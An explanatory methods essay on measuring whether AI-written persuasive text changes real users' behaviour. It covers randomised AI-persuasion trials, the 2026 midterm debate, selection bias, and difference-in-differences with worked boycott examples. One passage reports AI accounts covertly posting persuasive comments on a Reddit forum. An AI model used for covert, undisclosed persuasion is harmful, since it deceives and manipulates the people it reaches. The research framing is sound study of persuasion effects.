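# Pre-exposure trend checks and placebo periods for measuring whether AI-written persuasion changes what real users do

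## What is being measured, and what trials with recruited participants leave open

Pre-exposure trend checks and placebo periods are two ways to test an estimate of cause and effect. Researchers need them when they could not assign a treatment at random and must compare people who ended up with it to people who did not. In a trend check, the analyst looks at whether the two groups were already drifting apart before the treatment began. A placebo period is an earlier period that the analyst treats as though the treatment had begun then. Because it had not, the estimated effect should be close to zero, and if it is not, something other than the treatment is producing it.

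Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write persuasive text such as campaign messages and social media posts, and people on a live platform mostly choose for themselves which of it to read. The question is whether such a text, as deployed, changed what its readers did. Readers are the users who saw or read the text. Seeing or reading it is their exposure, and the exposure date is when this first happened. Non-readers are the comparison users, who had no exposure. Comparing the two groups directly is usually misleading, because people who stop to read a boycott appeal, for example, were often already leaning towards a boycott.

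### Attitudes and behaviour, readers and populations

An attitude is what a person reports thinking, typically as agreement with a statement on a numbered scale, while behaviour is what the person does, such as signing a petition, giving money, posting or voting. Attitudes are easier to measure, and most research on AI persuasion has measured only them. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans. Of the twelve comparisons it used, ten measured attitudes or ratings of the message and one measured what people intended to do. Only one measured behaviour, which was whether participants went along with a persuader's answer in a quiz, so the meta-analysis provides very little evidence about boycotts or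 donations.

There is also the matter of whose behaviour. The effect on readers is the average difference between what readers did and what the same people would have done without exposure (the literature calls it the average treatment effect on the treated). The effect on a population is an average over everybody, including the many who never saw the text. If reading has no knock-on effect on non-readers, a simple product links the two:

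effect on the population's average = share of the population who read × effect on readers

If a text makes its readers post once more a week, and 2 users in 100 read it, the platform's average rises by 0.02 posts a week. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that in practice the share of people who read a text matters more than how persuasive it is. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while hardly any message is tens of times more persuasive than the average one. This is a good reason for anyone worried about elections to study reach, and also a reason not to infer the effect on readers from a population total. The total could be tiny because hardly anyone read a powerful text, or because everyone read a text that had almost no effect.

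### What the trials found

The clearest evidence comes from randomised trials, in which software assigns each participant at random to a persuasive conversation or a control conversation on a neutral topic. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average beforehand, so any later difference between them that is larger than chance would produce is due to the conversation.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments, with 18,978 text conversations involving 6,923 people. They compared AI systems with laypeople, winners of an online persuasion tournament, champion debaters and professional canvassers. The canvassers shifted policy attitudes by 6.9 points on a 0 to 100 scale relative to the control conversation, and the AI systems shifted them by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did.

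The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked with a persuading AI, with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, or, in the control group, with an AI on a neutral topic. Each could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. People who had talked with the persuading AI gave 21.3 pence more on average than the control group, and people who had talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. In September 2026, about four and a half months later, the researchers gave the same people another £1, asked again, and found no detectable effect of either kind of conversation. In the attitude experiments, the AI's effect on the people who returned had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

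An earlier trial, from April 2026, measured a more political act, signing a petition. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) assigned 14,779 British adults across two studies to talk with an AI about either one of several real petitions or a neutral subject. The researchers counted a signature only if the participant went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, agreed to receive emails and clicked to sign. The persuasive conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

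The same trial bears on whether attitude studies can stand in for studies of behaviour. The first study crossed five AI models with three kinds of conversation, making fifteen experimental conditions. Across those conditions, the correlation between attitude change and signatures was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second study, it was 0.18. Neither was distinguishable from zero. These correlations compare conditions, so they do not show that the people who changed their minds were different from those who signed. They are also imprecise. With fifteen points, the 95% interval around 0.05 runs from roughly −0.47 to 0.55, and with only eight points, the interval around 0.18 is wider still, so there could easily be a moderate link.

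Loading the conversation with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes, but it ranked last of the eight strategies for signatures, at 16.2 points compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the model mix every technique. In exploratory analyses, the effects on attitudes appeared mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, while the effects on behaviour appeared mainly among people who already did. A survey of opinions could therefore miss an appeal that gets sympathisers to act without changing anyone's mind.

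### What an assigned conversation cannot show

Everyone in these trials had signed up for paid research on the recruitment site Prolific, at about £12 an hour. The software then gave them a conversation, so none of them had come across a text in a feed and chosen to read it. The trials therefore measure how a persuasive conversation affects people who agree to have one for money. People who read an AI-written appeal on a live platform are a different group, there for different reasons.

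It is hard to say whether effects would be larger or smaller outside trials with paid participants. They may be smaller, because paid participants give an AI several minutes of attention that few people would give a stranger's post. In the comparison with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the attitude conversations ran for a median of 14 minutes and that such engagement is hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. But effects could also be larger, because people who choose to read a boycott appeal are likely to include many sympathisers, and the petition trial found most of the change in behaviour among sympathisers.

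Conversation can also persuade people more than text they only read. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes an earlier British trial with more than 42,000 participants in which conversations were 41% to 52% more effective than single static messages, depending on the model. Static text can still change attitudes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, lists an experiment with 25,982 participants in which AI-written policy messages shifted agreement by 9 percentage points and human-written ones by 8.

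The acts also required little of participants. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that donations of a fraction of a pound may not generalise to real decisions about giving. The objection seems right, but it applies less to posting on a social platform, which also takes little effort. Timing is a bigger problem for studying posting. In both trials, participants got the chance to act minutes after the conversation, in the same session, whereas a platform's users go back to their ordinary week.

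### The dispute over influence outside trials

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, written two weeks after the US midterm elections of November 2026, argues that the strong persuasive effects AI shows in trials have not appeared in public life. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, and Republicans, who did about 90% of that spending, lost badly. If the ads had been changing minds, he reasons, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Some campaigns also used AI chatbots to text voters. In one of them, only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and only 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Covert foreign operations that used ChatGPT have also mostly failed to find an audience. None of the five in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point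 scale of how far such campaigns spread.

Others had reached similar conclusions about the total. Bengio and colleagues found limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread in the real world, or that it is effective relative to what humans write. They give three reasons to expect this: getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it, being wrong has more serious consequences in real life than in a laboratory, and competing messages may dilute any single one. Simon considers getting someone's attention harder than being persuasive. After the vote, Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use AI in ads.

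We can infer less from this about the effect on readers than it first appears. Suppose the texting campaign's chatbot switched 10 of every 100 people who replied from one candidate to the other, an enormous effect by the standards of political advertising. Since 1.7% replied, 0.17% of the targeted voters would have switched, and the gap between the candidates among those voters would have moved by 0.34 points, because each switch takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other. Even if everyone who replied had switched, the gap would have moved by only 3.4 points, which is still smaller than the error in the polls. The election result therefore can't distinguish between no effect and an effect far larger than any in the trials.

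The 1.7% reply rate doesn't capture how the first message affected voters who read it but didn't reply. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, campaigns were using the tools to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them.

The argument from the polls is weaker still. October polls would already reflect any voters the ads won over in September, so only later persuasion could make the result differ from the polls. Polls are also wrong for reasons unrelated to advertising. A party that expects to lose has more reason to spend heavily and try new tools, so heavy spending and defeat can go together even when the spending helps. To measure the effect of the AI ads, one would need to know how Republicans would have done without them, and neither the result nor the polls show that. Many of the ads also used a medium other than text. James Talarico, the Democrat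 who won the Texas Senate race, was one of the candidates most often shown in deepfakes, which are fabricated images or recordings of real people, so his victory is not evidence about written appeals.

Tadepalli's evidence suggests that the total effect in 2026 was probably not huge, since a huge swing across the electorate towards the side that used AI most would be hard to square with these results. He attributes the missing influence largely to attention, which trial participants volunteer but a persuader has to win in ordinary life. If that is the whole explanation, few people read the texts, and the effect on those who did could be as large as in the trials. He also suggests that people willing to join a study hold their beliefs less firmly and trust the AI by default, which would make the effect on real readers smaller than in the trials. That is a reasonable guess, but it cannot be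 tested with election totals.

Linch's estimate of AI persuasion has the same ambiguity. He ranks current AI between a median human and a median professional, lower than the trials suggest, because its reach and visible impact seem low. But his definition of persuasion includes capturing attention and influencing masses of people, so he counts low reach as lower persuasive ability. His ranking therefore has little bearing on how a text affects someone who reads it.

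Some evidence comes from real users on live platforms rather than recruited participants. Linch describes a covert experiment in which researchers from Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The AI accounts seem to have changed minds more often than about 98% of the forum's human users. However, these users had come to have their views challenged, and the experiment recorded whether they changed their minds, not what they did afterwards. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that AI-written consumer complaints were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation than human-written ones. Compensation is a behavioural outcome, but consumers decide for themselves whether to use AI, and those who do may have stronger cases or be more persistent. The estimate is therefore only as reliable as the study's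 method for separating the effect of AI writing from these differences.

The trials give good estimates for people who did not choose their exposure, and the public record gives a rough upper limit on the total effect. After the midterms, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) still listed the technology's effectiveness among the fundamental open questions. The effect on people who came across an AI-written text in ordinary use and read it has to be estimated from records of what they did next. However extensive those records are, they do not show what the same people would have done without reading the text.

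### The missing number

In a hypothetical example, some users of a social platform are already calling for a boycott of a company. In week 0, an AI-written appeal for the boycott appears, and some users read it that week. The platform's records show the average number of boycott posts per user in that week and in the four weeks before.

| Average boycott posts per user | Week −4 | Week −3 | Week −2 | Week −1 | Week 0 |
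|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Non-readers | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

In week 0, readers posted 3.3 times on average and non-readers 1.5 times. The raw gap of 1.8 posts does not measure the appeal's effect, because readers were already posting twice as much as non-readers in every earlier week, before the appeal existed.

The effect on readers compares their 3.3 posts with the number the same people would have written in week 0 had they never seen the appeal. Call that number C. It is the counterfactual, the outcome in a version of events that did not happen, and it appears nowhere in the table. With it, the raw gap splits in two:

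3.3 − 1.5 = (3.3 − C) + (C − 1.5)

The first bracket on the right is the effect on readers. The second is selection bias, the part of the gap that would exist without any exposure. The two always add up to 1.8, but the table alone doesn't show how large each one is. If readers would have posted as often as non-readers without the appeal, C is 1.5 and the appeal accounts for the whole gap. If they would have stayed at their week −1 level, C is 2.6, the effect is 0.7 and the other 1.1 is selection bias. If they would have posted 3.3 times anyway, perhaps because the company was in the news, the appeal had no effect. C could also be higher than 3.3, which would mean the appeal made readers post less.

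In the donation trial, the control group's average donation could serve as C because random assignment had made that group comparable to the people who talked with the persuading AI. Nobody was randomly assigned to read the boycott appeal. Adding more users to the table would make the 3.3 and the 1.5 more precise, but C would remain unknown because we cannot observe what readers would have done in week 0 without reading the appeal. Any estimate of the appeal's effect therefore depends on a claim about C, and the only evidence for that claim is what non-readers did and what readers did in the weeks before.

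## How people who read AI-written text differ before they read it

The raw gap of 1.8 posts in the boycott table is the sum of an effect and a selection bias. The same is true of the raw gap for any behaviour in any period, and writing the sum in general form makes it easier to see what a study has to remove.

Give every user two numbers for the week. Y(1) is how many posts the user writes after reading the text, and Y(0) is how many the same user writes without reading it. The platform records Y(1) for a reader and Y(0) for a non-reader. With E[ ] standing for an average over a group, the raw gap is

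E[Y(1) | readers] − E[Y(0) | non-readers]

Now subtract E[Y(0) | readers], which is the unknown number C from the table, and add it back again:

raw gap = (E[Y(1) | readers] − E[Y(0) | readers]) + (E[Y(0) | readers] − E[Y(0) | non-readers])

As in the table, the first bracket is the effect on readers and the second is selection bias. This split assumes only that other people's reading doesn't change what non-readers do.

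Selection bias comes only from differences in Y(0), what people would have done without reading the text. Readers can therefore be unusually easy to persuade without biasing the estimate. If an appeal mostly reaches sympathisers, and sympathisers are the people it moves to act, as in the petition trial, then the text has a larger effect on readers than it would have on other people. Selection bias can also be negative. If the appeal mainly attracts newcomers who seldom post about the company, then C, the readers' average without the text, is below the non-readers' average, and the raw gap understates the effect.

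Before exposure everybody's behaviour is Y(0), so the raw gap between readers and non-readers is all selection bias. In the table it was 1.0 posts in week −4, then 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 in the following weeks. The records therefore show the selection bias for every week except week 0, the week of exposure. If the bias stays constant, an analyst can subtract it. If it changes in week 0, the change remains after the subtraction and can't be distinguished from an effect of the text. A small change in that week can therefore distort the estimate more than a large but steady difference between the groups.

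Readers differ from non-readers for several reasons, some much more stable than others. Interest in a subject changes little over a few weeks, and how active people are online is partly stable. Ranking algorithms adjust what they show people as their behaviour changes, and a passing event can lead people both to read the text and to act differently in the same week.

### Lasting interest in the subject

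Grok, xAI's AI assistant, replies publicly on the social platform X when a user tags it in a thread. Requesting a reply is one of the most deliberate ways to read AI-written text, and the political party of the people who do it differs by bot. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, examined more than 1.5 million English-language fact-check requests that X users sent to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity.

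Comparing Grok's readers with other users of X therefore partly means comparing Republicans with Democrats. Suppose the outcome is the number of posts attacking a Democratic senator. Grok's readers would probably write more of these posts than other users, and Perplexity's readers would write fewer, whatever the bots' replies contained. Grok would then appear to turn people against the senator, and Perplexity would appear to win them over.

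Some people who ask Grok to verify a post have already made up their minds. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 verification requests to Grok from January and February 2026 and used a language model to classify them. The model classed 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no real question. Users sometimes tag Grok to mock the person who wrote the post, and in those cases Grok's answer probably doesn't cause the hostile posts that follow.

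The most detailed evidence on who sees covert political posts predates generative AI. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) linked survey answers from 1,496 American Twitter users to the posts in their feeds between April and November 2016. The Internet Research Agency was a Russian organisation whose accounts posed as Americans. One percent of the respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70% of exposures to the agency's posts, and 10% accounted for 98%. Strong Republicans saw roughly nine times as many of these posts as Democrats or Independents did.

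Few of these people had looked for Russian posts. Most of the posts reached them as retweets from ordinary accounts they followed. People choose whom to follow partly by their politics, so readers and non-readers can differ in interest even when nobody chooses the text itself.

A raw comparison would almost certainly have shown that people who saw more of the posts voted for Donald Trump more often, as they would have even without the posts. Eady and colleagues instead compared each respondent's views and preferences shortly before the election with their answers in April, which removes the effect of differences between people that stay constant over time. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or votes. Relative to no exposure, the estimated change in Trump's vote was −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78.

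That result is a causal estimate only if nothing else changed the opinions of exposed and unexposed respondents differently between the surveys, which the researchers call a strong assumption. The result also mostly describes committed Republicans, who had little room to move further towards Trump. The same posts might have had a different effect on undecided voters.

Party loyalty hardly changes within a few weeks, so political interest of this kind is the easiest source of selection to subtract. But a stable trait can affect behavior more in some weeks than in others. A committed Republican posts more about politics in the week of the party convention, while someone with no interest in politics does not, so the gap between their posting widens that week even though their level of interest hasn't changed.

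### General activity online

Someone who spends four hours a day on a platform is more likely to come across any given text than someone who visits once a week, and usually writes more posts about everything. Readers of a text therefore tend to post more about its subject than non-readers do, even before they read it and even if they are no more interested in the subject.

*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) describes how people who see an advert on Facebook can already differ from those who don't. A user has to visit Facebook during a campaign to see its advert. People who are more likely to visit also tend to be more active across the web, which makes them more likely to buy or sign up for something online, with or without the advert.

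Habits like these are fairly steady, but people have busy and quiet weeks. A user at home with flu scrolls more, and is therefore more likely to read the appeal, but may well post more too. The illness did not affect what the user did in the weeks before, so the earlier records show no sign of this difference.

Whether activity counts as a constant source of selection can also depend on whether the analyst measures it in posts or in proportions. In the boycott table, readers posted exactly twice as much as non-readers in each of the four weeks before the appeal, so the ratio between the groups was constant. But both groups were posting more each week, so the gap between them grew from 1.0 post in week −4 to 1.3 in week −1.

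### Targeting by a ranking algorithm

On most large platforms, software selects what each person sees. Gordon and colleagues explain that Facebook selects adverts by auction. Each advert's score combines the advertiser's bid, the advert's quality and the predicted probability that the user will take the action the advertiser wants, such as making a purchase.

The software here predicts whether a person will act, not whether the advert will cause them to. A user who would buy the product anyway can score as high as one whom the advert would persuade. The system therefore tends to pick people with a high Y(0), and a platform that targets well by this standard will produce a large selection bias.

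The system also updates its predictions during a campaign, which changes who is most likely to see the advert. A feed that ranked unpaid posts by predicted engagement would similarly change who sees a boycott appeal. For example, a user might start posting about the company, and the software would detect the new interest and show them the appeal a few days later. The rise in posting would then have led to the exposure. Subtracting the user's average posting from the previous month would not remove this rise, because the user was not yet interested in the company then.

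An algorithm that relied only on fixed traits such as age or home town would be less of a problem, because those differences would also have existed in the earlier weeks. Outside researchers seldom know which kind of algorithm they are studying.

### A passing event

Sometimes a single event makes people both read and act. If a newspaper reports that the company in the boycott example has poisoned a river, angry customers search for the story, find the AI-written appeal and post about the company in the same week. They might have posted just as much without the appeal.

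Requests to Grok often seem to be prompted by something happening at the time. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examines 169,137 requests from March to May 2025, each paired with Grok's reply. Of these requests, 79.8% were replies to existing posts, and 38% concerned politics. Among the users, 76.8% asked only once, and the most active 1% made just 8.56% of the requests. That last share is far lower than it was for the Russian posts, so a few heavy users were not behind most of the activity. However, the data are a random sample of Grok's replies, so some users who appear once will have asked more often. They also cover the bot's first months on the platform, when many people were probably trying it out.

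The median Grok reply got 44 views, so Bobek and colleagues infer that its main reader is the person who requested it. A study of how these replies affect people would then be looking at people who had just seen a claim that bothered or amused them enough to ask about it. Their posts over the next few hours would reflect that claim as well as the reply. Repeat and one-time requesters had similar kinds of accounts, but this comparison leaves out everyone who never asked.

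Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, tracked the desktop browsing of 45,386 American households from October 2024 to July 2025, including their searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo. They identified 1,008 households that began using ChatGPT regularly and compared each with households that would begin later. Leaving out households that never adopted ChatGPT should remove some of the lasting differences between people who adopt such tools and people who don't.

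Conventional searches rose by 8.84 a week in the first four weeks of regular ChatGPT use, then fell. In weeks 20 to 30 they were 13.80 a week lower than expected from the comparison (95% interval about 5 to 23), a gap equal to about 39% of adopters' earlier average of 35.34. This estimate seems to depend almost entirely on the 366 households that adopted before February 2025, because few of the others had used ChatGPT for long enough.

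Households' searches first rose and later fell far below their old level, perhaps because ChatGPT gave people new things to look up before it replaced their searches. Shi and colleagues point out that a household might also turn to ChatGPT because it has begun a job hunt or a new project, which would increase its use of both ChatGPT and search. This explains the early rise better than the later fall, since the end of a job hunt would ordinarily just return searches to their old level. A job hunt could still contribute to the fall if, for instance, the person found a job and spent less time at the home computer. The researchers conclude that the pattern does not establish that adopting ChatGPT caused the decline.

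In the weeks before ChatGPT adoption, the two groups' searches showed no detectable divergence. This is some evidence against lasting differences in interest and gradual drift, but a job hunt that began in the same week as ChatGPT use would not show up in those earlier searches.

Shi and colleagues also studied a change whose date the households did not choose. On 5 February 2025, OpenAI made ChatGPT's web search available to people using it without an account. Compared with users of Google's Gemini, these households used ChatGPT more afterwards, but their conventional searches showed no overall change, with a margin of error of nearly four searches a week either way. Households that had previously searched little cut back by 3.71 searches a week. The contrast with the adoption figures is a reason not to treat the 39% as the effect of ChatGPT, but it does not measure selection directly, because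 these households were already using ChatGPT and gained only one feature.

### When writers do the selecting

People choose whether to write with AI as well as whether to read what it writes, and the same arithmetic applies. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*, used an AI detector to score LinkedIn posts published between June 2025 and February 2026. Scores ran from 0 for human-written to 1 for AI-generated. Across 872,469 posts, allowing for the date and the author's number of followers where known, a move from 0 to 1 goes with about 6% fewer reactions such as likes (coefficient −0.057, log scale). When the researchers compared posts by the same author, the same move goes with about 16% more reactions (+0.146).

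The sign changes because authors who use more AI on average get fewer reactions. The coefficient on an author's average score was −0.361, or about 30% fewer reactions. A comparison across all posts mixes this difference between authors with differences among each author's own posts.

For comments, the bias was in the opposite direction. The coefficient was +0.953 across posts but only +0.189 within the same author, because heavy AI users attract more comments in general. Even on one platform, with one detector and largely the same posts, differences between authors hid a positive association with reactions and greatly inflated the association with comments, so there is no standard discount for correcting a raw gap for selection.

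These numbers reflect selection by writers, so they don't show how people who read AI-written posts differ from people who don't. The +0.146 may not be the effect of using AI either, because comparing an author's posts with each other controls for the author's lasting traits but not for other differences between the posts. Wu and colleagues note that people may use AI for the posts they most want to succeed. Writers would presumably put more effort into those posts in other ways too.

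The authors' posting rates give another reason for caution. Authors whose AI scores rose between the first and second halves of their posting history posted 10.7% more often in the second half. Those whose scores fell also posted 4.5% more often, which greater AI use cannot explain. Those whose scores barely changed posted 5.7% less often.

### How large the error can be

To measure the error in an observational estimate, researchers need a randomised experiment that gives the correct answer. Gordon and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's owner, Meta, analysed 663 Facebook advertising experiments that began between November 2019 and March 2020. In each, Facebook had randomly withheld an advertiser's campaign from part of the target audience. Many experiments tracked several outcomes, so there were 1,673 comparisons in all.

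The researchers then set aside the control groups and tried to get the same answers by comparing users in the rest of the audience who had seen the advert with those who happened not to. They could adjust for more than 5,000 facts about each user, including age, interests, recent activity, Facebook's own prediction of whether the user would act, and up to a month of earlier behaviour on the same outcome.

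One of their methods, a form of propensity-score matching, used these facts to estimate each user's probability of seeing the advert. It then sorted users into 100 bands by that probability and compared exposed with unexposed users within each band. The other method, double machine learning, also predicted each user's outcome and combined the two predictions.

They measured effects as lift, which is the effect on exposed users as a percentage of what those users would have done without the advert. In the boycott table, if C is 2.6 the lift is 0.7 ÷ 2.6, or 27%. An analyst who took the non-readers' 1.5 for C would report 1.8 ÷ 1.5, or 120%, and be wrong by 93 percentage points. Typical errors in the real data were of a similar size:

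| Outcome | Median lift in the experiments | Median lift, propensity scores | Median lift, double machine learning | Median error, double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 173% | 83% | 115 points |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a cart | 18% | 176% | 58% | 103 points |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 64% | 24% | 57 points |

For final steps, the typical error was more than ten times the typical effect. The errors were larger than the differences between the medians because they varied a great deal from one campaign to the next. Some estimates were too low, so an advertiser could not have fixed the errors by scaling every estimate down.

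Each adjustment method came closer to the experimental result than the raw gap did in roughly four out of five cases, and double machine learning removed at least half of the error in more than half of cases. But for 75% of the outcomes where the experiment found a statistically significant lift, the double machine learning estimate still differed significantly from the experimental one.

Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. Whether a user sees an advert depends on the state of an auction at that moment, and platforms typically do not keep records of auction states for later analysis. An outside researcher studying AI-written posts would usually know far less about each user than Gordon and colleagues did.

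These were adverts, and nobody knows whether the errors would be as large for AI-written appeals. An ordinary post does not go through an auction built to find likely buyers, which should reduce the selection bias. But people decide whether to stop and read an appeal, which could increase the bias, whereas most users who missed an advert had made no decision about it. The researchers also adjusted for past behaviour as one variable among others, rather than subtracting each group's earlier behaviour from its later behaviour as difference-in-differences does, so their results do not test that method.

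The errors were smaller when few people would have taken the action without the advert, because selection then has little to distort. They were larger for remarketing, which targets people who have probably dealt with the advertiser before, than for campaigns aimed at new customers. A boycott appeal that circulates mainly among people who already want a boycott is more like remarketing.

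## How difference-in-differences estimates the effect of reading

Difference-in-differences estimates C, the number of posts readers would have written without the appeal, by taking readers' recorded posting just before exposure and adding the recorded change in non-readers' posting over the same period. In *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026) call it arguably the most popular way to study cause and effect without a true experiment. They add that economists understand the basic version well, but that practice can become ad hoc in more complicated cases. Reading on a live platform is one of these cases, because people find a text at different times and the logs often misrecord who read it.

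### The calculation

The analyst starts with a table that has one row per user per week. Weeks when a user posted nothing need a row too, because leaving them out would make occasional posters look like regular ones.

| User | Week | Boycott posts | Reader | Exposed yet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 3 | yes | no |
| A | 0 | 4 | yes | yes |
| B | −1 | 0 | no | no |
| B | 0 | 1 | no | no |

Next comes the exposure date, which in the boycott example is week 0 for every reader. Week −1 then serves as the baseline. Non-readers have no exposure date, so the analyst follows them over the same calendar weeks. They should be people who were using the platform at the time and could have come across the appeal. An analyst may go further and pick non-readers who resemble the readers, but the arithmetic stays the same:

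- change among readers: 3.3 − 2.6 = 0.7
- change among non-readers: 1.5 − 1.3 = 0.2
- estimated effect on readers: 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5

The raw gap in week 0 was 1.8 posts, so the method attributes 0.5 of it to the appeal and 1.3 to selection bias. This is equivalent to setting the missing number, C, at 2.6 + 0.2 = 2.8.

### The parallel-trends assumption

Write R for the readers' average and N for the non-readers' average. The estimator is

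estimate = (R after − R before) − (N after − N before)

The same four numbers also give the gap after exposure minus the gap before it. Since the gap before exposure is all selection bias, this leaves

estimate = effect on readers + (selection bias after − selection bias before)

The estimate is therefore correct if selection bias is as large after exposure as before. This is the parallel-trends assumption, and its usual form is

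E[Y(0) after − Y(0) before | readers] = E[Y(0) after − Y(0) before | non-readers]

The assumption is that readers' and non-readers' average posting would have changed by the same amount if nobody had read the appeal. Each group's average can change over time, and the two groups can start at very different levels.

A simple model from Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2023), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, makes clear which differences drop out. Suppose that without the appeal, user i's posts in week t would be

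Y(0) = a_i + b_t + e_it

Here a_i is the user's lasting level, b_t is the week's effect on all users, and e_it is everything else. A committed activist has a high a_i in both weeks, so subtracting week −1 from week 0 removes a_i. A busy news week raises b_t for both readers and non-readers, so subtracting the non-readers' change removes that increase.

Only e_it can bias the estimate. Suppose that, even without the appeal, news of the poisoned river would have raised posting in week 0 by 0.3 more among the people who became readers than among non-readers. The estimate would still be 0.5, but the appeal's effect would be only 0.2.

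### Changes before the recorded exposure date

The subtraction also requires that the text have no effect on behaviour during the baseline period, before the recorded exposure date. Economists call this assumption "no anticipation".

On a platform, the most likely violation is an exposure date recorded too late. A log may register a user's first click on an appeal after the user has already seen its full text in a feed, or members of a private group may have shared the appeal for a week before it appeared in public. Suppose such early reading had raised the readers' average in week −1 by 0.2. Without the appeal they would have posted 2.4 times that week, so C would be 2.6 and the effect 0.7. The method would give 0.5, because it would treat part of the effect as the readers' normal behaviour.

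People can also react to a text before they read it. If an organiser announces that an appeal is coming, supporters might hold back their posts until it arrives. That would lower the baseline and make the estimate too high.

An analyst who distrusts the recorded date can use an earlier baseline. With week −2 as the baseline, the estimate is (3.3 − 2.4) − (1.5 − 1.2) = 0.6. But the two groups' trends then have to be parallel for two weeks instead of one.

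### Which reasons for reading are compatible with the assumption

Whether trends are parallel depends on why people read. *Selection and parallel trends* (Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich, 2022) shows what the assumption requires for different kinds of choice. Parallel trends holds for every way users might choose based on the factors that systematically influence whether they read only if those factors do not predict how much their posting would have changed without the text. The assumption might still hold for one particular pattern of choice because errors happen to cancel, but an analyst would rarely know the pattern well enough to rely on this.

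Difference-in-differences is easiest to use when people choose to read the appeal because of a lasting trait, such as an interest in politics. Trends are then parallel if interested and uninterested people would have changed by the same amount without the appeal. This can fail, for example, in the week of a party convention, when only interested people post more.

Ladd and Lenz studied a similar case, which Jun and Lee (2024) describe in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences*. Some British newspapers suddenly switched their support to Labour before the 1997 election, and Ladd and Lenz compared the change in Labour voting among those papers' readers with the change among similar people who did not read them. Because the switch was abrupt, most readers had presumably chosen their newspaper for other reasons. The choice to read a boycott appeal is more closely tied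 to the outcome, because someone who opens one usually knows what it is about.

The assumption of parallel trends is harder to defend when the user or a ranking algorithm chooses what the user reads based on the user's recent behaviour, because bursts of posting tend to fade. If part of the readers' 2.6 posts in week −1 came from a burst that would have faded anyway, C is below 2.8 and the estimate is too low. In that case, trends are parallel only if unusually high or low posting carries over in full, on average, to the next week.

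Ghanem and colleagues derive the size of the error in a simple model. Let ρ be the fraction of a user's departure from the overall average that carries over from one week to the next. If the choice to read depends only on traits and events before exposure,

error = (ρ − 1) × gap between the groups before exposure

With ρ at 0.9 and a gap of 1.3 posts, the error is −0.13, so an estimate of 0.5 would mean a true effect of 0.63. The error grows with the starting gap, which is a reason to prefer non-readers who start close to the readers. Ghanem and colleagues' reanalysis of a US job-training programme is consistent with this. Plain difference-in-differences gave an estimate far from the correct answer, which was known from a randomised experiment. Adjusting for participants' characteristics reduced both the starting gap and the error.

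People may also read because they expect to gain something. For example, a supporter might open the appeal hoping to find arguments to use in posts. This is compatible with parallel trends if, without reading the appeal, people who expect to gain more would have changed their posting by the same amount as people who expect to gain less. That seems plausible when the expectation comes from a lasting taste for such material, but much less plausible when the supporter was about to start a campaign that week.

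Finally, people may read because of something that happens in the week of exposure, such as the river story. If the analyst puts no limits on how people choose, parallel trends can be guaranteed only if, without the appeal, every user's posting would have changed by exactly the same amount. Ghanem and colleagues call this a "no-free-lunch" result and point out that analysts can test the equal-change condition with data on the comparison group. In the boycott example, every non-reader's count would have to rise by exactly 0.2, which is impossible because people write whole numbers of posts. The analyst therefore cannot justify the method from the data alone and also needs an argument about how people came to read.

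### Counts, percentages and yes-or-no outcomes

Between weeks −1 and 0, non-readers' posting rose by 0.2 posts, or about 15%. If readers would have added the same number of posts, C is 2.8 and the effect is 0.5. If their posting would have risen by the same percentage, C is 2.6 × 1.5 ÷ 1.3 = 3.0 and the effect is 0.3. Comparing percentage changes is the same as comparing changes in the logarithms of the averages.

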